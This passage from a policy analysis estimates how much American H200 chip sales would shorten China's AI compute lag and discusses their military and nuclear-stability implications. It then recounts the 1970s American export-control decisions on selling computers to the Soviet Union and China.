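Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a sale multiplies the rival's usable computing power by r, the lag shrinks by

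time saved in years = ln r ÷ ln g

If the leader's computing power grows fourfold a year (g = 4), it doubles every half year, so doubling the rival's computing power cuts the rival's lag by half a year. The approved chips would multiply China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents by 1.35. With the American total at 14.4 million, this would reduce China's lag from about 14 months to between 11 and 12.

Several growth rates could serve as g. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown 4.2 times a year since 2018 by McGuire's figures and about 5 times a year since 2020 by IFP's. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, or 3.3 times a year. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year since 2024 (Epoch AI). The training figures fit best for comparing who can train the most advanced model, and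 the slower ones for comparing how much AI a country can run.

The next table shows the months saved, starting from 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Chips delivered | r | g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 H200s, the most Nvidia could have delivered by mid-November | 1.05 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| All approved chips, displacing half of Huawei's output | 1.19 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
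| All approved chips, displacing nothing | 1.35 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| All 3.4 million chips requested, if each equals an H200 | 2.21 | 10.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty about China's starting computing power matters as much as the choice of g. With g = 4, the approved chips save China 3.8 months if it began with 1.8 million H100-equivalents and 1.6 months if it began with 4.8 million. The chips Nvidia has delivered save less than three weeks in every column.

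McGuire wrote that three million H200s would give China "at least a two-to-three-year boost", while the table's method gives about six months for the same sale. His figure is larger because he compares the sale with what China could make by itself, and Chinese output grows slowly. In his aggressive scenario, it rises from about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2 million in 2027, so g is only 1.6. Three million H200s would multiply the 2026 figure by about 3.4, and growth at that rate would take ln 3.4 ÷ ln 1.6 = 2.6 years to do the same. McGuire's figure is the right one for estimating how long China would need to replace the imports, but the six-month figure is better for estimating how far China trails the United States.

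One company can also gain much more than the national average. Suppose a Chinese developer trains its models on 50,000 H100-equivalents and receives 150,000 H200s. If it uses them all for training, its computing power for training quadruples, which saves a year at g = 4. The country's most advanced model could then improve by more than the national figure suggests. But the developer couldn't use the new chips in its other businesses, and Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power doesn't go to frontier models.

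The saving from a single sale also shrinks over time. If the rest of China's stock doubled in a year, the approved chips would add only 17 per cent to it, and the saving would fall from 2.6 months to about 1.4. China would have to keep buying to keep the gain. Huawei's progress will make the H200 less attractive. IFP expected no Chinese chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027. If the 960DT doubles the 950's speed, as Huawei's plans suggest, it would roughly equal the H200 on paper.

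These calculations all assume that the extra chips work as well as the existing ones and that computing power is the buyer's main constraint. The saving is smaller if data or engineers are scarcer than computing power.

### When the military comes first

Even an accurate national total doesn't show how much computing power the Chinese military would gain. The government can put military needs first, by paying more than other customers or by ordering a company to free up capacity. If a military task needs 20,000 chips and the country has 2.8 million, the military can get them with or without a sale. In that case, the additional chips would mainly let civilian companies do more computing and train larger models.

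This priority argument is strong for most of the uses described earlier. The examples of mass translation and of searching programs for flaws each used 10,000 H200s, which together make up 0.7 per cent of China's computing power. The demand-side part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all Chinese businesses using AI models through paid software connections need only about 50,000 H100-equivalents. If the PLA used as much AI as all of those businesses, it would need less than 2 per cent of China's computing power. The approved sales therefore make a negligible military difference for work on this scale.

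The PLA has not always had priority access to China's chips. The Jiangnan Institute, for example, had trouble obtaining American hardware even though Chinese companies owned many thousands of suitable chips. Secret work may need separate machines, and officials may not want to take chips from companies they rely on for economic growth. In peacetime, a larger supply could therefore help low-priority military users.

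Priority helps less when a military task could use most of the country's chips. A very large cyber campaign, for example, might run millions of copies of a model at once. In wartime, foreign governments would probably cut off the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use remotely, leaving 1.8 million. A campaign that needed 1.5 million would take 83 per cent of those and leave little for the economy. If all the approved chips were also in mainland China, the campaign would take 54 per cent of the larger total. But the buyers reportedly must keep most of their American allowance in other countries, where the chips would be of less use in such a war.

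Frontier training is the other exception, because the PLA can't give priority to a model that nobody has been able to train. The government could try to combine existing chips for one very large training run, and China nominally has enough of them. But they belong to many companies, are in different places and include Nvidia and Huawei models that run different software. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's. A large batch of identical H200s in one data centre would avoid most of these problems. For training a model that the PLA could later adapt, 150,000 H200s in one place would be more useful than the same number spread among a hundred companies.

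## From more computing to more military power, and the risk of war

A better AI model doesn't help an army until someone connects it to sensors, weapons and communications. The army also needs suitable data, tests of the finished system, and soldiers who know when to ignore the system's advice. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of drone swarms in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An AI system might find an excellent way to fly them, but the country would still have to organise factories and production. Its armed forces would then have to make thousands of smaller decisions about using the drones, and the people making them would have conflicting preferences and incomplete information.

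The same problem would arise with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches humans at many kinds of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the other by building AGI first. The country that did so would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that wouldn't be workable.

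### Adoption and diffusion

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces gain more than others from the same invention. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argued that a country needs the money to buy or build the technology and armed forces that can change their recruitment, training and operations to use it. The British navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals were committed to battleships and saw aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The Soviet Union tried for decades to do the same and failed.

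Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Technologies with civilian markets usually spread fast, so if military AI resembles commercial AI, an early lead will be short. If it depends on secret military research, or on more computing than most countries can afford, the lead will last longer. Chip controls raise the cost of computing for China and so tend to lengthen the lead, but they don't affect how well the PLA reorganises itself. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task, several years before language models could write useful software.

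Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, argues that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. He finds that the countries that rose in past industrial revolutions were those that spread a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, most widely through their economies. *Engines of Power*, which he wrote with Allan Dafoe in 2023, extends the argument to armed forces. It argues that such technologies have broad but slow military effects, many of which come indirectly through a more productive economy. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit military electrification as fully as Britain did.

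If Ding is right, H200s used by ride-hailing and car companies matter more than they seem to, and a lead of a few months in the best model matters little. The chips would add to military power slowly and mostly by strengthening the economy, much as ordinary goods do in Gowa's argument. However, Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases, and none of the technologies in them could do research or write software.

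### Chinese experts on the PLA's obstacles

The best public evidence on the PLA's own difficulties comes from Chinese specialists. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. Authors from the PLA and its academies wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Most thought the United States was ahead in military AI but hoped AI would help China overtake it.

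The last column of the table is a judgement based on the computing needs described earlier and does not come from Bresnick.

| Obstacle | What the Chinese authors reported | Would more accelerators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some records exist only on paper, and exercises differ too much from real combat | Partly, through simulation |
| Data processing | Sensors produce more data than the PLA can process in real time | Yes |
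| Sensors | Chinese sensors are worse than the best foreign ones, especially under water | Very little |
| Communications | Jamming cuts links to drones, and underwater links have a short range | Very little |
| Trust | AI systems cannot explain their advice and may fail in unfamiliar conditions | Partly, through more testing |
| Standards | Different weapons and data systems do not work together | Very little |

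Communist Party rules are another obstacle because they put some training data off limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick also doubts that the PLA has enough skilled staff and suggests that its centralised command may stop officers from making good use of advice from AI.

These articles are useful but dated. Few of them mention chips, but nearly all came out before the American chip controls of October 2022, so this does not show that the PLA had enough chips. Because public criticism of the PLA can harm a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, which may overstate some problems. The American armed forces also struggle with data, network security and trust, so these obstacles may slow both sides without changing the balance between them. By 2026, Bresnick and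 two CSET colleagues were impressed by how quickly the PLA was experimenting, and contrasted this with the long-standing "glacial pace" of American military procurement (The Decoder).

### AI agents and the speed of adoption

Much of the work that holds armed forces back is office work, such as digitising records, labelling images, writing software that connects incompatible systems and running simulated tests. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, can increasingly do this work. Miles Brundage, who wrote the chapter on competition in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If he is right, the long delay that Ding expects could become much shorter.

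Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects the same to happen with military hardware. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could make it ten times cheaper to develop and produce, even without better robots. His evidence includes the accounts of two space-launch companies, where research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they do now, mostly on making and launching rockets, so their costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale expects some of this to come from cheaper components. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may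 cost only a few thousand.

Agents would help both sides, so what matters is how quickly each can use them. A simple sum shows how the pace of adoption combines with the lead in AI:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − leader's adoption time

The earlier estimate put China 14 months behind in computing power. If its models trail by as much and both armed forces need the same time to adopt a model, the United States keeps a 14-month lead in the field. If the PLA adopts models a year faster, the lead falls to two months. Delivering all the approved chips would shorten the lead by only about another 2.6 months, but in this case that would be enough to put the PLA slightly ahead. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* similarly says that once models are good enough, a three-month gap can disappear if the other side is better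 at putting them to use.

If AI agents cut adoption to a few weeks on both sides, the side with worse models could do little to offset the other's lead by adopting faster. A short lead could then matter a great deal, if a few months of superiority were enough to do something decisive.

### Gradual and threshold models

In the gradual model of military AI, each improvement in AI adds a little military strength. A country that is a year behind has somewhat worse targeting, planning and cyber defence, and a chip sale that lets it catch up by a few months slightly reduces that disadvantage. The theories of Horowitz and Ding mostly fit this model.

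In the threshold model, the military balance changes little until AI gains a particular capability, such as locating every missile submarine or doing AI research without human help, and then it shifts abruptly. A chip sale matters if it determines which country gains that capability first or how long the leader is the only one to have it. Otherwise, the sale may hardly matter. Even a modest sale can be dangerous, but so can refusing to sell, because a country that expects to lose the race has a reason to disrupt it.

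Repeated tests could help distinguish the gradual model from the threshold model. The gradual model fits if each generation of AI finds submarines slightly more often than the last, while the threshold model fits better if several generations are useless and the next is reliable. It would also help to know how long armed forces take to start using a new capability, and how long rivals take to copy or counter it. A sudden advance has little effect on the balance if the other side has it too before anyone can exploit it.

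The evidence so far differs between software and hardware. AI became much better at cyber attack and at finding cryptographic weaknesses in 2026, which seems to fit the threshold model. But Zhipu apparently matched a leading American model at building exploits within about five months, and two American companies found the cryptographic weaknesses independently, so even if the thresholds are real, the leads have been short. There is no public sign of a comparable jump in fields that depend on ships, satellites or missiles. Governments might not recognise one immediately, since CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a single event or in a way that outsiders can observe.

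### How AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent

Nuclear weapons limit what a military lead can achieve. A country with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. Fearon compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but the United States cannot safely invade it. An American lead in AI would not make it safe to invade China either, as long as China kept a secure second strike.

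A "splendid first strike" destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI might make this possible. AI could look for submarines by combining sonar recordings, magnetic measurements and satellite radar images of their faint wakes. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. But covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay out for long. Navies can also play recordings of submarine sounds underwater as decoys.

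China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI can search satellite images for these launchers much faster than people can, which reduces the area an attacker would have to bombard. The defender can respond by covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers or driving faster, none of which needs advanced AI.

The attacker also has to destroy every target at once. Suppose it has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. The probability of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so a leader would have to trust an untested estimate.

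Winter-Levy is most uncertain about cyber attacks on the networks that carry launch orders. AI could find flaws that let an attacker delay an order long enough to help the rest of a first strike. But nuclear powers keep backup networks with different software, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even destroying a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed.

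Missile defence could in principle stop the weapons that survive a first strike, but it would have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and tell real warheads from cheap decoys. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider a reliable disarming strike unlikely, even with very advanced AI.

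Pimpale is the main dissenter. He expects a large lead in AI to make radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors cheap enough to overcome these difficulties, perhaps by the mid-2030s. More precise missiles could also carry smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it. In his example, AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while the rival's missile still costs $1 million. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and the tenfold reduction he forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. A rival could also see thousands of new satellites being launched and have years to respond.

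Better analysis of intelligence that a country already collects would be harder to notice. According to 80,000 Hours, this is one way rapid progress could open a "window of vulnerability", in which one side's weapons are exposed before it can adapt. Experts disagree about how much of an arsenal a first strike must destroy to be useful. Most academic theorists think destroying 90 per cent is nearly worthless, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the attacker, but the US government has long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. China therefore has reason to worry about American capabilities even if they fall well short of destroying its whole arsenal.

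A country that loses confidence in its deterrent may build more warheads or let junior commanders launch them, and either would make an accidental war more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that such a country is also more likely to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating its early-warning system. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict* reports that many Chinese experts also worry about rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war.

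Selling H200s to China would probably do little to endanger the American nuclear deterrent. American missile submarines can hide in the open ocean, and China needs sensors more than chips to find them. China's deterrent is more vulnerable because it has fewer warheads, although its submarines mostly stay near home, where they are easier to protect. A large and lasting American lead in AI is therefore more likely to threaten nuclear stability than the approved sales.

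### Selling, refusing and the incentive to act early

The danger from selling chips is greater in a conventional war. Fearon thinks AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. China would not need a disarming nuclear strike or even the world's best model to do this. More capable systems could also make Chinese leaders overconfident. According to The Decoder, the CSET researchers warn that the PLA may substitute AI for experienced officers and then misread an opponent's signals.

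Refusing to sell chips could provoke a preventive war, because a state that expects to become weaker may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Suppose China thought its chance of winning a war would fall from 50 per cent now to 20 per cent in ten years, and valued victory at 100. Waiting would reduce its expected gain from victory by (0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 30, so it would have a reason to fight now only if it expected the damage from war to be less than 30. Nuclear weapons make the expected damage far greater, so even a state in steady decline may choose to wait.

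But leaders act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if the strike were technically impossible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, warns that either country might attack if it thought the other was about to gain AI powerful enough to subjugate it. The attack could be sabotage rather than an invasion. In a theory called "mutual assured AI malfunction", countries deter one another from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that this will happen from the recommendation that governments should rely on it, and the prediction could be true even if the recommendation is bad.

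An American policy exercise about AGI provides some evidence for this logic. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants' views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise relations with China. Chinese officials might well reason the same way, particularly if they knew that CNAS had urged Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also describes the expectation of an overwhelming first-mover advantage as dangerous, and proposes making the AI industry more resilient to attack.

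It is much less clear that refusing to sell H200s would push China towards war. The approved chips would reduce its lag by only a few months, and Washington could cut off later deliveries. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying the H20 and requires import licences for the H200, which suggests it does not see these chips as its way to escape permanent inferiority. It would be more likely to fear such inferiority if the US imposed a much wider ban that seemed permanent and also covered chipmaking machines and rented computing.

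Selling might also fail to calm the competition. Brundage argues that fierce rivalry makes companies and countries neglect safety, and sales that help China catch up could make the rivalry fiercer. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in her chapter that the most dangerous time is a long period in which neither side knows what the other can do, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Her argument gives both countries a reason to disclose more about their capabilities, though neither argument settles whether to sell.

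Taiwan complicates the choice because TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. An essay in Lawfare argues that the flow of these chips to the United States gives Beijing an incentive to move against Taiwan sooner. Taking or disabling the factories could deprive American companies of their main supply and make the competition in AI more even, although the essay says politics will probably remain the main influence on China's decision. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also warns that treating AI as a winner-takes-all race makes conflict over Taiwan more likely.

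Chip sales could weaken this incentive by giving China a share of the supply that a war would interrupt. But the licensed chips equal only about 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will produce this year, so a halt in Taiwanese production would still hurt American AI companies far more than Chinese ones.

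## How the United States rationed computer sales to the Soviet Union in the 1970s

In the 1970s the American government had to decide how much computing power to sell to the Soviet Union. Soviet industry was far behind in computers. The CIA estimated that it built about 800 in 1970, while American companies built 16,000. Soviet leaders wanted Western machines to modernise their factories and economic planning, but the same machines could help design nuclear weapons and break codes. The historian Mario Daniels traces the resulting disputes in *Safeguarding Détente*, an article that DAAD (2024), the German academic exchange service, reprinted.

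The United States and its allies strictly embargoed large computers until 1971. For the rest of the decade they approved some sales and refused others. During this period, known as détente, the two superpowers tried to reduce tension through arms treaties and trade, and American officials thought the Soviets wanted computers badly enough to make concessions for them.

### CoCom's lists and exceptions

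The United States and its allies restricted strategic exports to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. Its members agreed on lists of goods that none of them would sell to those states without the others' consent. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) dates the controls on computers to 1958. A member government could ask for an exception, a one-time export of a listed item for civilian use, but a single objection could stop it.

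An American company first needed a licence from the Commerce Department, which consulted the Defense and State Departments and other agencies. Difficult cases went to the Export Administration Review Board, whose members were the secretaries of Commerce, State and Defense. The request went to CoCom only after this review.

The first big test came when the British manufacturer ICL wanted to sell two of its 1906-A computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The US government feared that the institute would also use them for nuclear test calculations. It had just refused to let Control Data, an American company, sell the institute a faster machine, and in November 1970 it vetoed the British sale too. Prime Minister Edward Heath then persuaded President Nixon to reopen the case. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department opposed any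 sale. In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale on condition that Britain applied the safeguards.

Heath's complaint was typical. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) describes how Western European governments had pressed for looser computer controls during the 1960s and enforced the existing ones less strictly. According to Gong, French exporters bypassed CoCom in 1972 by using a Swiss subsidiary to sell China a camera for tracking missiles.

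Official papers in the CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) describe 51 investigations into illegal trade, 18 of which concerned computers or related equipment. In 46 cases, CoCom-controlled goods had been shipped to communist countries, with a total value of about $9.5 million. That is less than the price of the single large computer that Washington refused to sell in 1977, but it includes only the smuggling that investigators noticed. They probably missed a good deal, since the Commerce Department had three professional employees to review 2,324 intelligence reports in a year. Most diversions took place in Western Europe, after the goods had left the United States under a valid licence.

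### NSDM 247

The British sale became the model for a general policy. On 14 March 1974 Henry Kissinger, then both secretary of state and national security adviser, signed *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), or NSDM 247, a secret White House directive on computer exports to communist countries. It set limits based on a computer's processing data rate (PDR), roughly the number of bits of instructions and data its processor can handle per second. Like the "total processing performance" that BIS now uses for AI accelerators, the PDR depends on both the speed of the arithmetic and the length of the numbers.

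Nixon raised the limit for routine computer sales from a processing data rate of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. The largest Soviet computer, the BESM-6, had a rate of 13 million, so the routine procedure let Soviet buyers get machines up to about two and a half times as powerful as the best their own country made.

Even routine sales had conditions. Under the directive's attachment, CoCom would approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer and the intended use. The seller had to visit the computer every month, or every quarter for weaker models, and report on its use. The buyer had to promise in writing to use the computer peacefully and to give the seller's staff access. The attachment also limited the computer's internal memory to 4.72 million bits, or about 590 kilobytes.

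For computers above 32 million bits per second, officials would consider each sale separately and approve only "demonstrably peaceful applications". The government approved several computers above this threshold.

NSDM 247 was much stricter about manufacturing. It kept the restrictions on the knowledge and equipment needed to design and produce computers, fast memories and electronic components, with small exceptions for less sensitive parts. For example, a Western company could teach a communist factory to make the mechanism that turned a magnetic disc, but not the head that read the data or the magnetic surface that stored it.

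The directive also ended the stricter treatment of China, which would now face the same limits as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

The table lists the main decisions of the decade. A dash marks a system for which Daniels gives no PDR.

| Date | Buyer | Computer | PDR (million bits per second) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1971 | Serpukhov physics institute | ICL 1906-A | 44 | Approved |
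| December 1974 | Kama River truck factory | IBM 370/158 | 44 | Approved |
| By March 1975 | Aeroflot | Two Sperry Univac 1106 II | – | Approved |
| September 1975 | Intourist | Two IBM 370/158 | 88 | Refused |
| September 1975 | Chinese state importer | Burroughs B-7700 | – | Refused |
| September 1976 | Intourist | IBM 370/145 | 24.5 | Approved |
| October 1976 | China, for oil exploration | Control Data Cyber 172 | – | Approved as an exception |
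| June 1977 | Moscow weather centre | Control Data Cyber 76 | 723.5 | Refused |
| July 1978 | Tass news agency | Sperry Univac 1100 series | – | Cancelled |

### Kama River and Aeroflot

Soviet planners intended the Kama River plant to be the largest truck factory in the world, producing 150,000 trucks a year. They imported about $1.3 billion of Western technology for it. The plant's IBM 370/158 exceeded the new limit, but in December 1974 the US government said it would license the computer if there were sufficient safeguards. IBM took until March to accept the terms. It was reluctant to ask its employees to carry out surveillance, and the government expected companies to pay for the monitoring.

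Aeroflot, the Soviet airline, got two Sperry Univac computers for its reservation system on similar terms. Western engineers were to stay with the computers at both sites for three years, and the sellers had to report every month on how the buyers used them.

Soviet officials took the Kama decision as a sign that they could ask for more, and soon requested proposals for many new systems. They were partly mistaken, because the review board refused a much larger system for the state travel agency, Intourist, and approved a sale a year later only after IBM substituted a smaller model.

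### The exception for China

Nixon had begun to restore relations with China in 1971, partly to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. NSDM 247 was supposed to treat the two communist powers equally, but in practice it favoured the Soviets because they accepted inspections and Chinese officials would not.

In 1974 Control Data's French subsidiary agreed to sell China a Cyber 172 for $6.7 million, which China wanted for processing seismic data in the search for offshore oil. The sale needed approval from both the United States and CoCom, and the application reached Washington in May 1975. That September the review board refused to let another American company, Burroughs, sell China a B-7700.

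Deng Xiaoping, China's vice-premier, complained about such restrictions to President Ford and Kissinger in December. "Our problem is we have refused certain computers to the Soviet Union," Kissinger replied, according to a record in the National Security Archive. He added that Washington could probably approve computers "of considerable quality" for China. By the following July, he was losing patience with NSDM 247, the policy he had signed. When an official told him at a staff meeting that everyone else wanted to keep to it to avoid trouble with the Soviets, Kissinger asked, "Why would that be such a disaster?" (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1976).

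Control Data had meanwhile proposed a compromise in which one of its employees would work at the Chinese site for 18 months under a technical service agreement and might visit later. The Chinese importer agreed in principle but would not allow unrestricted access to the computer. These terms were much weaker than those the Soviets had accepted for Kama.

Ford approved the sale anyway. A National Security Council memorandum of 12 October 1976, in the CIA file, acknowledged that the sale met neither the safeguard requirements of NSDM 247 nor the rule of equal treatment. It justified an exception on the grounds that the secretary of state considered the sale to be in the interests of American foreign policy, and that the secretary of defense had concluded that, under the conditions attached, it would not add significantly to China's military potential in a way that harmed American security.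 The memorandum also stated that the sale set no precedent for China, the Soviet Union or any other communist country.

The timing suggests foreign policy was the stronger reason. Mao Zedong had died on 9 September, and Hua Guofeng had just taken over. Gong quotes American officials who called the sale "a gesture of support to the new Chinese leadership". The Pentagon agreed to it even though the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was taking a harder line on technology sales to the Soviet bloc. He apparently considered a similar risk more acceptable in China.

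The Cyber 172 was the most powerful computer that any capitalist country had sold to China. But American officials classed it as medium-range and normally approved computers of that class, so the exception had more to do with the weak safeguards than with the computer's speed. Control Data did not deliver the machine until September 1979, nearly three years after the gesture.

### The Cyber 76

In August 1975 Control Data applied to sell the Soviet Union a much larger machine, the Cyber 76, for $13 million. Its PDR of 723.5 million was 16 times that of the Kama computer and more than 22 times the limit for routine sales.

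The buyer was the Hydrometeorological Centre in Moscow, which wanted the computer for weather forecasting. This was a plausible use. Moscow, Washington and Melbourne were the three world centres that were to process data for a United Nations weather-watching system. The Moscow centre had only one BESM-6, with about a sixteenth of the computing power of a regional centre in Montreal. The American weather agency, NOAA, said that Soviet forecasts were consistently worse than American ones, mainly because the Soviets lacked a large enough computer.

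But the Cyber 76 was also one of the most powerful computers on the market, and the American armed forces used it for nuclear weapons design, missile guidance and code-breaking. Time reported in 1977 that the Pentagon, the NSA and several secret sites used a related model, the Cyber 74, to interpret data from satellites over the Soviet Union, decipher intercepted codes and analyse reports on Soviet submarine movements. The Soviets were asking for a faster machine than the one on which much of this intelligence work depended.

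The United States had even hesitated to let an ally buy the Cyber 76, originally called the CDC 7600. American policy was to deny France advanced computers that could help it develop nuclear weapons. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, Kissinger recommended an exception so that France's Atomic Energy Commission could buy a CDC 7600.

Control Data tried to meet these concerns by offering to station two employees, an engineer and a systems analyst, in Moscow full time. The analyst would have the only copy of the operating software's source code, and the computer would stop if anyone tried to run it with unauthorised software. A panel of 26 government experts, led by the National Bureau of Standards, considered the offer and found no workable safeguard that could rule out undetected military use. In June 1976 it unanimously recommended refusal.

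Control Data kept pressing its case for another year, while opposition grew. Defense Department scientists were increasingly alarmed by the prospect of a Cyber 76 in Moscow. Representative Robert Dornan and the activist Miles Costick persuaded 309 members of Congress, more than half, to ask President Carter to stop the sale, according to Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who also opposed it. In a Heritage Foundation paper that June, Costick (1977) argued that such computers were vital to both weapons and intelligence work.

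Carter at first favoured the sale but began to have doubts. The Commerce Department learned of them and refused the licence on 23 June 1977.

### Control Data's case for trade

Control Data had a serious case. The new computer would have given American forecasters better Soviet weather data, including data from two polar satellites. The company also pointed out that the Soviets had never broken a safeguard agreement, and even its critics could not cite a violation. (This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experts doubted that anyone would have detected one.)

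Control Data's chief executive, William Norris, complained to the Pentagon in March 1976 that its handling of export applications was "inconsistent", according to Phenomenal World's *Supercomputer* (2021). His complaint was understandable, because officials decided each case separately and avoided setting precedents, so a manufacturer could spend years on a sale without knowing whether it would get a licence. The company's Cyber 76 was a poor example of this problem, though, because it was far more powerful than anything Washington had approved.

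Hugh Donaghue, a Control Data vice president, told Congress that the sale would provide nearly 600 jobs for a year. He expected American computer companies to sell more than $2 billion a year to communist countries by 1985, which would support 100,000 jobs. He warned that if the United States held back, Japanese and West German companies would take the market and keep it, because customers that had built their systems around one supplier's computers would find it hard to switch.

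The jobs estimate for the single sale is believable, but the forecast for 1985 was very optimistic. American non-farm exports to the Soviet Union totaled only $819 million in 1976, and Time expected them to fall to $400 million in 1978. The main problem was that communist countries had too little hard currency, money that Western sellers would accept. OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study for Congress, also found that export controls were not the main obstacle to trade as a whole, though they did matter in a few industries the Soviets gave priority to, including computers. Control Data was therefore right that the controls hurt its business, but removing them would not have created the market it described.

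The warning about foreign competitors was stronger for medium-sized computers than for the Cyber 76. European companies could offer alternatives to many American machines, but their largest computers were less advanced, so the Soviets preferred to buy American ones.

Control Data also argued that trade could discourage communist countries from designing their own disk drives and printers. Its plan for Eastern Europe included a phase called "limiting indigenous development", which would use restrictive licences for this purpose. The company expected these countries to buy complete computers from it later. However, its Romanian joint venture lost money, and the larger plan failed.

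### The Bucy report

Control Data told Congress that selling a computer did not transfer technology, because a computer was only "an application of technology". The best-known reply came from J. Fred Bucy, a physicist and senior executive at Texas Instruments. He led a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, and the panel's report on export controls appeared in February 1976.

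Bucy's panel held that know-how matters more than finished products. A country that learns to design and manufacture computers, rather than just buying one, can make as many as it wants, improve them and apply the same skills to weapons. The panel thought the most effective way to transfer know-how was to combine design information, manufacturing information and teaching. It considered taking a product apart to copy it ineffective.

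It also argued that a technological lead is a head start in time. The leading country has to solve each problem itself, while a follower can also learn from the leader. The United States should therefore withhold the crucial elements of revolutionary advances for as long as possible. Sharing knowledge is also irreversible, because a supplier can stop sending spare parts for a computer but cannot make foreign engineers forget what they have learned.

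Soviet experience supports much of this. In 1967 the Soviet government decided to import and copy foreign computers, and Cappiello argues that this decision led it to abandon much of its original research. The Soviet bloc's main project, the Ryad series, copied the IBM 360 but never caught up with the West. Some experts still worried about copying. Bohdan Szuprowicz, a specialist on Soviet computing, told Time that Moscow seemed to be buying samples of the most advanced computers it could get as patterns for its own.

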